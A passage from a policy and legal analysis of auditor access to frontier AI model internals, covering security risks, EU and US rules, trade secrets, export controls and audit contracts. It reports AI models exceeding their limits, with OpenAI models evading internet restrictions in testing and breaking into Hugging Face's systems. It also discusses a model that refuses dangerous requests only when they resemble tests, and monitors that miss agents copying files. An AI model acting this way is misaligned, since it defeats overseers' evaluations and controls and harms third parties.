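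The attack shows that access to output probabilities can reveal some of a model's architecture, but it does not reach the deeper layers and falls far short of stealing the model. An auditor who reads activations doesn't need the attack, because the recordings show the dimensions directly. Those from the invented model have 100 layers of 16,384 numbers each. A developer that considers these dimensions secret has to trust the auditor with them or hide them behind tools that return only finished results.

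### Secrets that fit in someone's head

Training methods are harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the security levels to cover them, with help from 20 experts. The experts pointed out that some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party, and they worried more about people than about hacking. A cap on outbound data doesn't prevent such leaks, because an auditor can remember the idea after leaving.

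Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose, as their main defence, dividing the secrets so that few people know more than their own part. At the highest level, nobody may work in two of the most sensitive areas. This fits badly with auditing, because an auditor who wants to know why a model behaves differently in tests may need to connect its training data, reward system and internal computations, which are probably the work of different teams. Some auditors also work for competing developers, as METR does for Anthropic and OpenAI, and could unintentionally pass on an idea.

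Charnock, Williams and colleagues acknowledge that on-site evaluators may see more secrets than remote ones, sometimes by chance. They suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they take offsite and imposing cooling-off periods by contract. Narrowing the audit's question also reduces the risk. An auditor needs a model's activations, but not its training recipe, to find out whether it recognises tests. Finding out why it learned to do so requires at least some of the recipe, so the developer has to accept more risk.

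### Auditors compared with employees

A developer's employees already have much of the access that auditors ask for. Some researchers have kept weights on their laptops, according to *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. Suppose 100 employees can run code on the weights, and five auditors join them. If an auditor is as likely as an employee to steal the weights or be tricked into helping a thief, the risk from insiders rises by about 5%, or by about 15% if an auditor is three times as likely. Auditors who use a supervised interface for only a few weeks should add less risk than that.

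Auditor access creates two risks beyond the number of people involved. The auditor's employer is another organisation for attackers to break into, probably with a much smaller security budget than the developer's. An interface built for auditors also gives attackers new code to exploit, even if the auditors are honest. Having auditors use the developer's devices on its premises mostly solves the first problem. The developer could reduce the second by giving auditors the tools its own interpretability staff already use.

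Even so, many developers would struggle to justify refusing auditors on security grounds alone, because five supervised auditors look like a modest risk compared with the insiders who already have access. The SL2 measures do not address insiders, so a developer at that level already relies on its employees' honesty. Some insiders are now AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recounts how OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

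The case for refusing auditors access gets stronger as the developer's security improves. If only 20 employees can reach the weights, adding five auditors increases the number of people with access by a quarter. Some experts RAND consulted wanted numbers that low, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A developer that restricts access this tightly can reasonably ask auditors to pass the same checks as its staff. Under the draft SL5 standard, those checks include a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances and, for the most sensitive roles, interviews with the applicant and their references.

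## What current laws and the White House accord require

A developer may refuse to host auditors even when it could do so safely, and whether anyone can overrule it depends on the jurisdiction. The European Commission has been able to demand a model's weights since August 2026, and can fine a company that refuses. American rules are much weaker. Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028, but only of the company's compliance with the law. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors, but they haven't specified what those auditors may see.

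### The EU can demand the weights

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives the European Commission two ways to investigate a general-purpose model. First, *Article 91*, in the Commission's online edition of the Act, lets the Commission request the documentation the developer must keep, plus any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. A scientific panel of independent experts can ask the Commission to make such a request. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 91* gives 2 August 2026 as the date this power took effect.

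Paperwork would not settle whether a model recognises tests, since the developer may never have checked. *Article 92*, in the same European Commission edition, lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself. It can do this when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel. The Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code." (An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another.)

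Source code is not the same as weights, though. The toy model's source code would be three lines with six blanks, and the model's flaw is in the numbers that fill them. A developer could have handed over only the code and argued that this satisfied Article 92.

The European Commission closed this gap on 20 July 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which sets out how evaluations work. Under it, the Commission may request model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model." It may ask for everything the developer's own employees can access, and more. The Commission evidently did not accept Google's 2021 argument against reading source code. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

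This access looks sufficient for the test-recognition audit. The regulation does not define "system state", but activations seem the most natural reading for a language model. On that reading, recording activations counts as inspecting the system state, and suppressing a pattern that a probe found counts as modifying it. Gradients are not on the list, but anyone who can run code on the weights can compute them. I am less confident about access to old checkpoints.

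The developer has to provide every element of the model that the evaluation needs, but it could argue that an earlier checkpoint is a different model and so isn't covered.

A developer can also effectively refuse access by making it too slow or restricted to use. The Commission must therefore specify the technical means, conditions and deadline in its decision, and it can set a minimum speed. The developer may not impose constraints that "materially impede" the evaluation.

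The Commission can require the developer to turn off logging of the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This stops the developer from learning the tests and training its next model to pass them. It also creates some security risk, because a developer would use those logs to notice someone copying weights through an evaluator's account. A sensible compromise would be to record how much data leaves but not what the evaluator asks, and the regulation allows this.

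The Commission picks the experts. It can recruit them through an open call, keep a standing list or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. To judge their independence, it considers shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object in writing but has no veto. The rule on contracts could cause difficulty because many of the people who can do this work have recent agreements with developers. METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would presumably all have to declare their placements at OpenAI. Such agreements count against an expert but do not automatically disqualify them under the regulation.

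Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* reproduces the Act's rule that everyone involved in applying it must protect trade secrets, including source code. The rule covers appointed experts, and the Commission must assess their security before appointing them. But the regulation sets no minimum security standard, such as one of RAND's levels. Since access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", a developer could reasonably ask for the analysis to run on its own machines.

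A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under *Article 101* (European Commission edition). A company with a turnover of €50 billion would therefore risk a fine of €1.5 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to answer. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence points to an infringement, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, which a developer about to release its flagship model may fear more than the fine.

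All of this power belongs to the Commission. Auditors and universities have no right to apply for access and must wait for the Commission to appoint them. The Act also sets no schedule for evaluations, so a model may never be evaluated.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks for outside evaluations whether or not the Commission acts. Charnock and colleagues quote Appendix 3.5 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, under which signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations." The evaluators therefore test the model itself instead of only checking the developer's records.

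The developer finds the evaluators itself, and the duty in Appendix 3.5 does not entitle them to weights or activations. "Adequately qualified" also leaves a lot to judgement. The Code binds only the companies that sign it, but it has some legal force because, under Article 101, the Commission must take commitments under such codes into account when it sets a fine.

### Illinois and the yearly audit

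California's SB 53, passed in 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the state as trusting frontier companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies powers to verify the companies' claims. Neither SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act requires an independent audit (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

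Illinois has passed a law requiring independent audits of some frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to mandate such audits. The House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the audit duty applies only to "large frontier developers". The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

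Each large developer must then hire a third party every year for what the law calls "an independent audit of compliance". The developer chooses the auditor. The official summary on LegiScan mentions rules on access and on publishing the results, but not weights or model internals. According to the summary, the law also sets civil penalties for violations and rules out private lawsuits.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. This description is accurate for the company's conduct, but the law does not guarantee that anyone outside the company will check what the model has learned.

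### Checking the company or checking the model

SB 315 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which is their plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what the law and its framework require, while a model inspection examines the model itself, regardless of what the developer promised.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to test each new model on 500 dangerous requests and to release only models that refuse at least 495. The compliance auditor reads the test records, confirms that the tests came before the release, perhaps reruns a few, and finds that the model refused 498, so the company kept its promise. But if the model shares the toy model's flaw and all 500 requests read like safety tests, it will still help with a dangerous request in ordinary wording, and the audit report, though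 accurate, will not have made the public safer.

Inspections, by contrast, can miss a developer's unsafe practices. A developer might skip half its tests and still happen to produce a harmless model. An inspector who examined only that model would find nothing wrong, but a compliance auditor would see that the developer was likely to have an accident with its next one.

Sometimes the compliance auditor has to inspect the model too. If a developer promises in its framework to look for internal signs of deception before every release, the auditor needs to see that analysis and should probably repeat part of it. Charnock and colleagues note that SB 315 also requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A developer that promises outside inspections in its framework would have to follow through.

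This gives developers a lot of influence over their own audits. An ambitious framework gives the auditor more ways to find a violation than a vague one does. A legislature could reduce this influence by listing a few questions that every audit has to answer, such as whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

### Licensing the auditors

Other state laws from 2026 deal with who may audit AI systems. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two from California. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 only directs a legislative commission to study licensing such organisations and recommend a law,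 which legislators could consider in early 2027.

None of these measures gives anyone access to a model. They could make access easier to negotiate, because a developer would have less reason to say that it cannot tell a serious auditor from an amateur. For weight-level access, the standards would have to cover the auditor's security as well as its competence. The ban in AB 1405 could affect nonprofit evaluators working in California if the state treats their work as an AI audit.

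### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a two-page document with four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

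The outside auditor's job is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). This goes beyond reading records, since an auditor could attack a monitoring system to test it, as METR did at Anthropic in March. But the company decides what its controls are intended to do, so a monitor designed to catch only AI agents that delete files could pass even if it misses an agent that copies them.

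The controls are also supposed to monitor the models' alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers want. An auditor could argue that it needs activations to judge whether that monitoring works. The developer could refuse, because the accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

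The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December, after its AI task force met with the six companies. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold its first board committee meeting.

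The auditors will therefore be in place up to a month before the standards they are presumably meant to check. The companies have not agreed a date for finishing an audit, so a signed contract is enough to meet the December deadline.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is right. For example, one signatory could invite interpretability researchers to examine its models for six months, while another could have an accounting firm review its written policies.

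### Early access for the government

A separate executive order, signed on 2 June 2026, told a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework under which developers give the federal government access to models for up to 30 days before release, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) adds that the framework is voluntary and that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a release.

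The government has kept the framework confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether its testers only send prompts to models or also examine their internals. The order also provides for classified benchmarks, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework.

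The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that nobody knows who the evaluators are or whether they are competent. A secret approval gives no real assurance to people worried about AI risk, and others may suspect that the company got it through political connections. Cato has the same doubts about secret rejections, citing the administration's use of export controls against a model that the administration considered unsafe. Such access may well help the government find dangerous capabilities, but it does little to build public trust, which is much of the reason for having outside auditors.

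### Should access be a legal right?

Supporters of a mandate mostly argue from developers' incentives. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, responding in May 2026 to reports that the White House might oversee the testing of models before release, said the idea recognized that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*). The Transparency Coalition argues that auditors need access to a developer's internal systems to verify that it follows the law. It compares these auditors to the accounting firms that check large companies' books, and notes that one such firm, Arthur Andersen, collapsed after approving Enron's. The example is less reassuring than the Coalition suggests, because Andersen approved Enron's books despite having access to them.

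An investigation at OpenAI is better evidence for a mandate. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days there investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. With a right like the Commission's, they could have insisted on both.

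The accord's signatories defended voluntary terms by declaring that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, though they said it may eventually make sense to turn their commitments into law. Singer and colleagues defend a law, but make a more careful argument for flexibility. AI changes so quickly that legislators who act early may entrench policies that do not work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed, and developers hold much of the technical expertise. For example, a 2024 statute that gave auditors a fixed list of interpretability tools would already look dated.

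The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The Center warns that a badly designed system of assessments could protect AI companies more than people.

Voluntary access has also come sooner than legally required access. METR was working inside Anthropic in March 2026, almost two years before Illinois will require its first audit, and Anthropic's chief executive has since committed the company to hosting evaluators. But a developer can withdraw voluntary access, and it has the most reason to do so when an auditor is about to find something embarrassing.

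The EU regulation gives the Commission a right to demand access, backed by fines, without fixing the technical details in law. A separate decision for each evaluation sets the tools and conditions. American legislators could copy this approach and extend the right to approved independent auditors, while developers and auditors continue to work out the practical terms through voluntary placements. The table compares the rules as they stood in early December 2026.

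| Instrument | Who can demand access | To what | Who picks the auditor | If the developer refuses | Weights or internals mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and 2026 regulation | European Commission | Documents and the model, up to employee-level access or beyond | Commission | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Nobody; signatories commit to outside evaluations | The model | Developer | Commission considers Code commitments when setting fines | Not in the duty to use outside evaluators |
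| Illinois SB 315 | Auditor hired under the law, from 2028 | Evidence of compliance | Developer | Civil penalties | Not in the official summary |
| California SB 53 | No outside auditor | Developers' disclosures | No audit required | No audit to refuse | No auditor access to either |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Nothing; they set standards and create a register | Developer, from the register | No audit required | No auditor access to either |
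| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody | Nothing; it orders a study of licensing | No audit required | No audit to refuse | No auditor access to either |
| White House accord | Nobody; six companies volunteered | Whether controls work as intended | Developer | No legal penalty | Not in the auditor's task |
| June 2026 executive order | Nobody; the government may ask | Models, up to 30 days before release | Government | No power under the order to block release | Unknown; the framework is confidential |

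## Trade secrets, export rules and liability

A trade secret shared with an auditor under a confidentiality agreement is still legally a secret. Trade secrets, the usual reason developers give for not showing auditors a model's internals, are therefore less of an obstacle than they seem. Export law is a bigger problem for some auditors. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, by letter alone, to cut off every foreigner's access to its two newest models.

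### Sharing a secret without losing it

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue in US federal court when someone takes or leaks its trade secrets. Under the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because people who could profit from it don't know it and can't easily find it out by proper means. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) sets almost the same test, requiring "reasonable steps under the circumstances" to keep the information secret.

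Weights easily pass the test of value. A developer can pass the test of reasonable measures while still giving some outsiders access. Brundage and colleagues note that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to attack their systems. Protection ends when the owner discloses the secret to someone who has no duty to keep it. An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement has that duty, so the weights remain a trade secret however closely the auditor examines them.

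The agreement also gives the developer grounds to sue if a secret leaks. Both laws prohibit disclosing a secret in breach of a duty of confidence, or using one that you know came from such a breach. If an auditor describes a training method to a friend at a competitor and the friend knowingly uses it, the developer can sue both. Victims may be entitled to double damages and legal fees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*. Damages are a weak remedy for the worst leaks, though, because a nonprofit auditor with $20 million cannot pay for a model that cost $1 billion. Tlaie and Farrell sensibly treat confidentiality agreements as one layer of protection, alongside technical and physical ones.

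Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, facts that an employee has memorised can be trade secrets, but the employee's personal skills are not. By the same logic, an auditor may not take one developer's training recipe to another, but may use the skill in fitting probes they gained on the job. US law also permits reverse engineering, so a developer that wants to stop auditors from reconstructing parts of the model should prohibit it in the contract.

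Audit findings need separate treatment. Suppose an auditor finds that a model refuses dangerous requests only when they resemble tests. The finding would embarrass the developer, but a competitor could hardly use it to build a better model, so it probably isn't a trade secret. The developer could still suppress it by contract, because many confidentiality agreements cover everything the signer learns on the job, which is much more than trade secret law protects.

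### Could a US law force developers to give access?

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation", and trade secrets can count as property. A developer could argue that a law mandating audits takes its trade secrets.

The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984). Companies that wanted to register a pesticide had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data. Monsanto objected to the agency disclosing its data and using them to assess competitors' applications. The U.S. Supreme Court considered what Monsanto could reasonably have expected would happen to the data, which depended on when it submitted them.

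| Data submitted | What the law provided at the time | Is disclosure a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing specific about disclosure | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality for trade secrets | Possibly, unless the company is compensated |
| After 30 September 1978 | Disclosure on stated terms | No |

A company that applied after 1978 knew the terms in advance, and the Court treated its submission as made voluntarily in exchange for the advantages of registration.

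Massachusetts lost a similar case over cigarettes. A 1996 law required manufacturers to list each brand's ingredients by relative amount. According to the appeals court in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the state could publish the lists whenever this "could reduce risks to public health". The court struck the law down because it found the health gains speculative and the harm from losing the secrets enormous, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts had also offered no substantial benefit in return, since the companies were already selling a legal product. The decision is a weak precedent because the judges agreed on the result but not on the reasoning, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2004) wrote of its "disarray".

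Neither case was about access without publication. An audit law could require the auditor to keep the weights and training methods confidential, so the developer's competitors would learn nothing new. The economic loss that mattered so much in the Massachusetts case would then be small. Even if a court found a taking, the usual remedy is compensation, which should be low if the secret has been kept.

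A developer that trains a model after the law passes knows that an auditor will examine it. The developer would have a better argument about models it trained earlier, although the first row of the table suggests that a company gets little protection from the law having been silent.

The developer's strongest takings argument may be against the auditor's right to enter its premises. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers a right to enter their land. The Court said that health and safety inspections would generally not be takings, particularly when the government requires them in return for a permit or other benefit. A private auditor with a legal right to work in the developer's office is somewhere between an organiser and an inspector. A legislature could largely avoid this problem by letting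 the developer provide a remote interface instead.

The government could also tie the audit to a benefit, such as eligibility for government contracts. Permission to sell the model might not be enough. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit, and a judge might apply the same reasoning to AI models.

A law that requires access, keeps the secrets confidential and leaves the weights on the developer's machines therefore has a good chance of surviving a legal challenge, while one that makes developers publish their weights or training methods probably would not. Trade secret law is less of an obstacle in the EU. Under the Trade Secrets Directive, acquiring a trade secret is lawful when EU or national law requires it, so a developer can't use trade secret law to resist an evaluation ordered under the AI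 Act, though the Act's duty of confidentiality still applies.

### What patent courts do with source code

American courts already make companies show their most valuable code to people working for their competitors. If one company accuses another of copying its patented method, its experts need to read the other company's source code to prove it. The federal court for the Northern District of California, which covers most of Silicon Valley, publishes a model protective order for such cases. It works roughly as follows:

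- The code sits on a secured computer in a locked room with no internet connection. The experts can search and read it, but cannot copy it to another device.
- They can ask for paper copies of limited portions that they need for court filings or expert reports. They cannot print code just to read it elsewhere.
- The side that receives the code keeps a record of everyone who has inspected it.
- Each expert's name, employer and recent clients go to the code's owner in advance. The owner can object, but has to show that the risk of harm outweighs the other side's need for that expert.
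- People who see the most sensitive technical material may not help write patent claims in the same field until two years after the case ends.

Most of this would work well for AI audits. The rule on objections is particularly useful because it lets a developer exclude an auditor who works for a competitor without giving developers a general veto over auditors.

The offline computer used for code review in patent cases is less suited to model audits, because an auditor has to run a large model thousands of times on the developer's hardware, while a patent expert only has to read code. A cap on outbound data would also have to replace the limit on printed pages. The ban on later work would need to be narrower, because if nobody who had seen one developer's internals could examine another's, there would soon be no experienced auditors left. A ban on building competing models, or advising on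 how to train them, would address the actual risk.

Patent litigants also have a judge who can settle disputes, such as whether an expert may print forty pages, and punish anyone who breaks the court's order. In a voluntary audit, the developer usually makes these decisions itself, so the contract should name an arbitrator who can rule within a few days.

### When showing a model to a foreigner is an export

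US export rules cover information as well as goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the rule and explains that citizens and lawful residents do not count as foreign. If a British researcher on a work visa opens a file of controlled weights in San Francisco, the developer has, under this rule, exported them to Britain.

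The rule depends on what counts as a release. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that giving someone access to the weights probably counts, while letting them chat with a model probably doesn't, since the user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, has long taken a similar view of ordinary software. As the law firm Wiley Rein summarises it in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), foreigners may use a program on a US server without this being an export, provided they can't download it and receive no code or controlled technology.

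Weight-level access through an interface falls between these cases. An auditor in London who receives only a probe's accuracy learns almost nothing about how to build the model, but one who downloads a layer of weights or hears an engineer explain the architecture may have received technology under the export rules. Keeping the weights on the developer's machines therefore reduces the export risk as well as the risk of theft.

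The US government briefly included model weights on its list of export-controlled items. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, with exceptions for low-risk destinations. It added no new limits on access through apps and APIs. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the control did not apply to deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of organisations based in certain allied countries. This exemption would have helped the staff of a British evaluator, but perhaps not a freelancer or a visiting academic.

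The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but a year later GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, described it as still legally in effect. BIS formally removed the control on weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A developer should now rarely need a licence to show weights to an auditor from an allied country.

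The government can change that immediately for a particular company. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement as soon as the recipient gets it. The letter covered the Mythos and Fable models and applied to every foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could deploy the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The head of BIS later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed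 the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

The legal basis for the controls was doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that the letter treated remote use of a model as an export, contrary to three published BIS opinions, and an Anthropic customer sued. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls, including those on deemed exports (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). These legal doubts would be of little help to an auditor with access to weights. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls weights "the cleanest fit" for export control, because they are the technology itself.

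The exemptions also show how foreign auditors could lose access. On 26 June, before lifting the controls altogether, the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and "certain trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos 5. An outside auditor was exempt only if the government chose to name it. At the time, Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious a flaw in Fable's safeguards was, a kind of question an independent evaluator could help to settle. An audit team with foreign members should therefore include some US citizens or permanent residents who can finish the work if the foreign members are shut out.

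### What the auditor risks

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a federal crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and it lets victims sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a system that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse information they were allowed to obtain. An auditor who deliberately opens a forbidden folder of checkpoints could therefore be committing a crime, while one who uses permitted activations to investigate an unapproved question is probably only breaching the contract.

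In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a developer from suing an auditor, and it is unclear whether testing a model for deception counts as security research. Defending against even a weak lawsuit could cost a small nonprofit more than the audit did.

Auditors also take a risk when they report a problem. US law protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. This gives little protection to an auditor who finds something dangerous but legal, which is likely while so few laws govern how models behave. The EU directive is broader, covering disclosures that reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest.

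An auditor can also be subpoenaed in a lawsuit to which it is not a party. If a model helps someone commit a crime and the victims sue the developer, their lawyers will want to know what the auditor found and when the developer heard about it. A confidentiality agreement does not defeat a subpoena. A judge can cancel or narrow a subpoena that asks for trade secrets, but may instead require the auditor to hand over its notes under a protective order.

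A developer might try to keep an audit report from being disclosed in litigation by having its lawyers commission the audit, so that it can claim legal privilege over the report. Capital One tried something similar after its 2019 data breach. A federal court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report anyway, because the consultant would have produced much the same report without any litigation. Auditors should resist such arrangements also because a report controlled by the developer's lawyers is very hard to publish.

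### Safe harbours and the liability gap

A safe harbour is a law or promise that protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers and developers to create targeted safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, available only to auditors who follow established best practices. They also want these protections to avoid "a liability gap".

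Suppose an auditor skips half of its planned tests and declares a model safe, and someone then poisons a water supply with the model's help. If a safe harbour blocks the victims' claims against the auditor, and the developer persuades a court that it acted reasonably by relying on the audit, the victims may recover nothing. The safe harbour would also have given the auditor less reason to be careful.

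The solution is to protect auditors from claims about access while keeping them liable for careless work. A developer could not sue an auditor for running an agreed analysis or for reporting a danger to a regulator. People injured by an auditor's negligence could still sue it, and passing an audit would not change the developer's own liability. The auditor would need insurance and probably a cap on its liability, since no evaluator could pay for a catastrophe. A cap would leave some losses uncompensated, but without one a small evaluator would go bankrupt long before it had paid everybody.

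The condition about best practices is harder to apply because interpretability audits have few established practices. The parties could argue for years about whether an auditor had followed them. A safe harbour that depends on a short list of duties, such as staying within the written scope and reporting accidents promptly, would be more predictable. Developers can already offer this protection by contract, but their promises do not bind prosecutors or injured outsiders.

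### Clauses for an access agreement

These clauses assume that the auditor works on the developer's machines and takes no copy of the weights.

1. The agreement names the models, the checkpoints and each permitted operation, including whether the auditor may change activations, compute gradients or fine-tune. It also says which results allow the auditor to ask for more.
2. The developer authorises the auditor's access in writing. It promises not to sue over good-faith work within the scope, or over accidental access outside it that the auditor reports within a day.
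3. The developer marks what it considers secret. Confidentiality does not cover what the auditor already knew, or findings about how the model behaves.
4. The auditor may not reconstruct weights or use the developer's secrets for any other purpose.
5. The auditor names its staff in advance. The developer has five working days to object to anyone, with reasons.
6. The developer checks whether any staff member needs an export licence, and applies for it. If the government restricts foreign access during the audit, US members of the team take over and the deadline moves.
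7. Staff who have seen training methods may not build competing models or advise on training them for a year. They may audit other developers.
8. The developer logs access and checks material before it leaves, within two working days. The parties agree in advance on what the logs record and who can read them.
9. The auditor can publish its conclusions. The developer can remove only defined categories of material, by a fixed deadline, and the report shows where it did so.
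10. Nothing in the agreement prevents anyone from reporting a suspected violation or a serious danger to a public authority.
11. An auditor who receives a subpoena tells the developer promptly, if the law allows it. The developer pays for any attempt to limit the subpoena.
12. The developer covers the auditor's costs if others sue over properly conducted work. The auditor carries insurance for negligence and has no protection for deliberate leaks.
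13. The developer can suspend access for a specific security reason, but not because of what the auditor has found. The auditor may say publicly that a suspension happened.
14. An independent arbitrator settles disputes about access within five working days.
15. At the end, the auditor returns secret material but keeps the records needed to support its conclusions, in a place both sides have approved. The developer deletes any unsafe versions of the model made for the audit.

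## Approval by a public authority under the EU Digital Services Act

A developer that negotiates its own access agreements chooses its auditors. Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms and search engines, public authorities decide which researchers may study the internal data of the largest platforms, and the platforms must cooperate. Researchers have been able to apply since October 2025, but the authorities had approved no applications by mid-September 2026.

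### Why the EU stopped relying on volunteers

Before the Act, researchers depended on whatever the platforms chose to offer, as Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains. (Coimisiún na Meán is Ireland's media regulator, and it matters a great deal here because most of the big platforms have their EU base in Ireland.)

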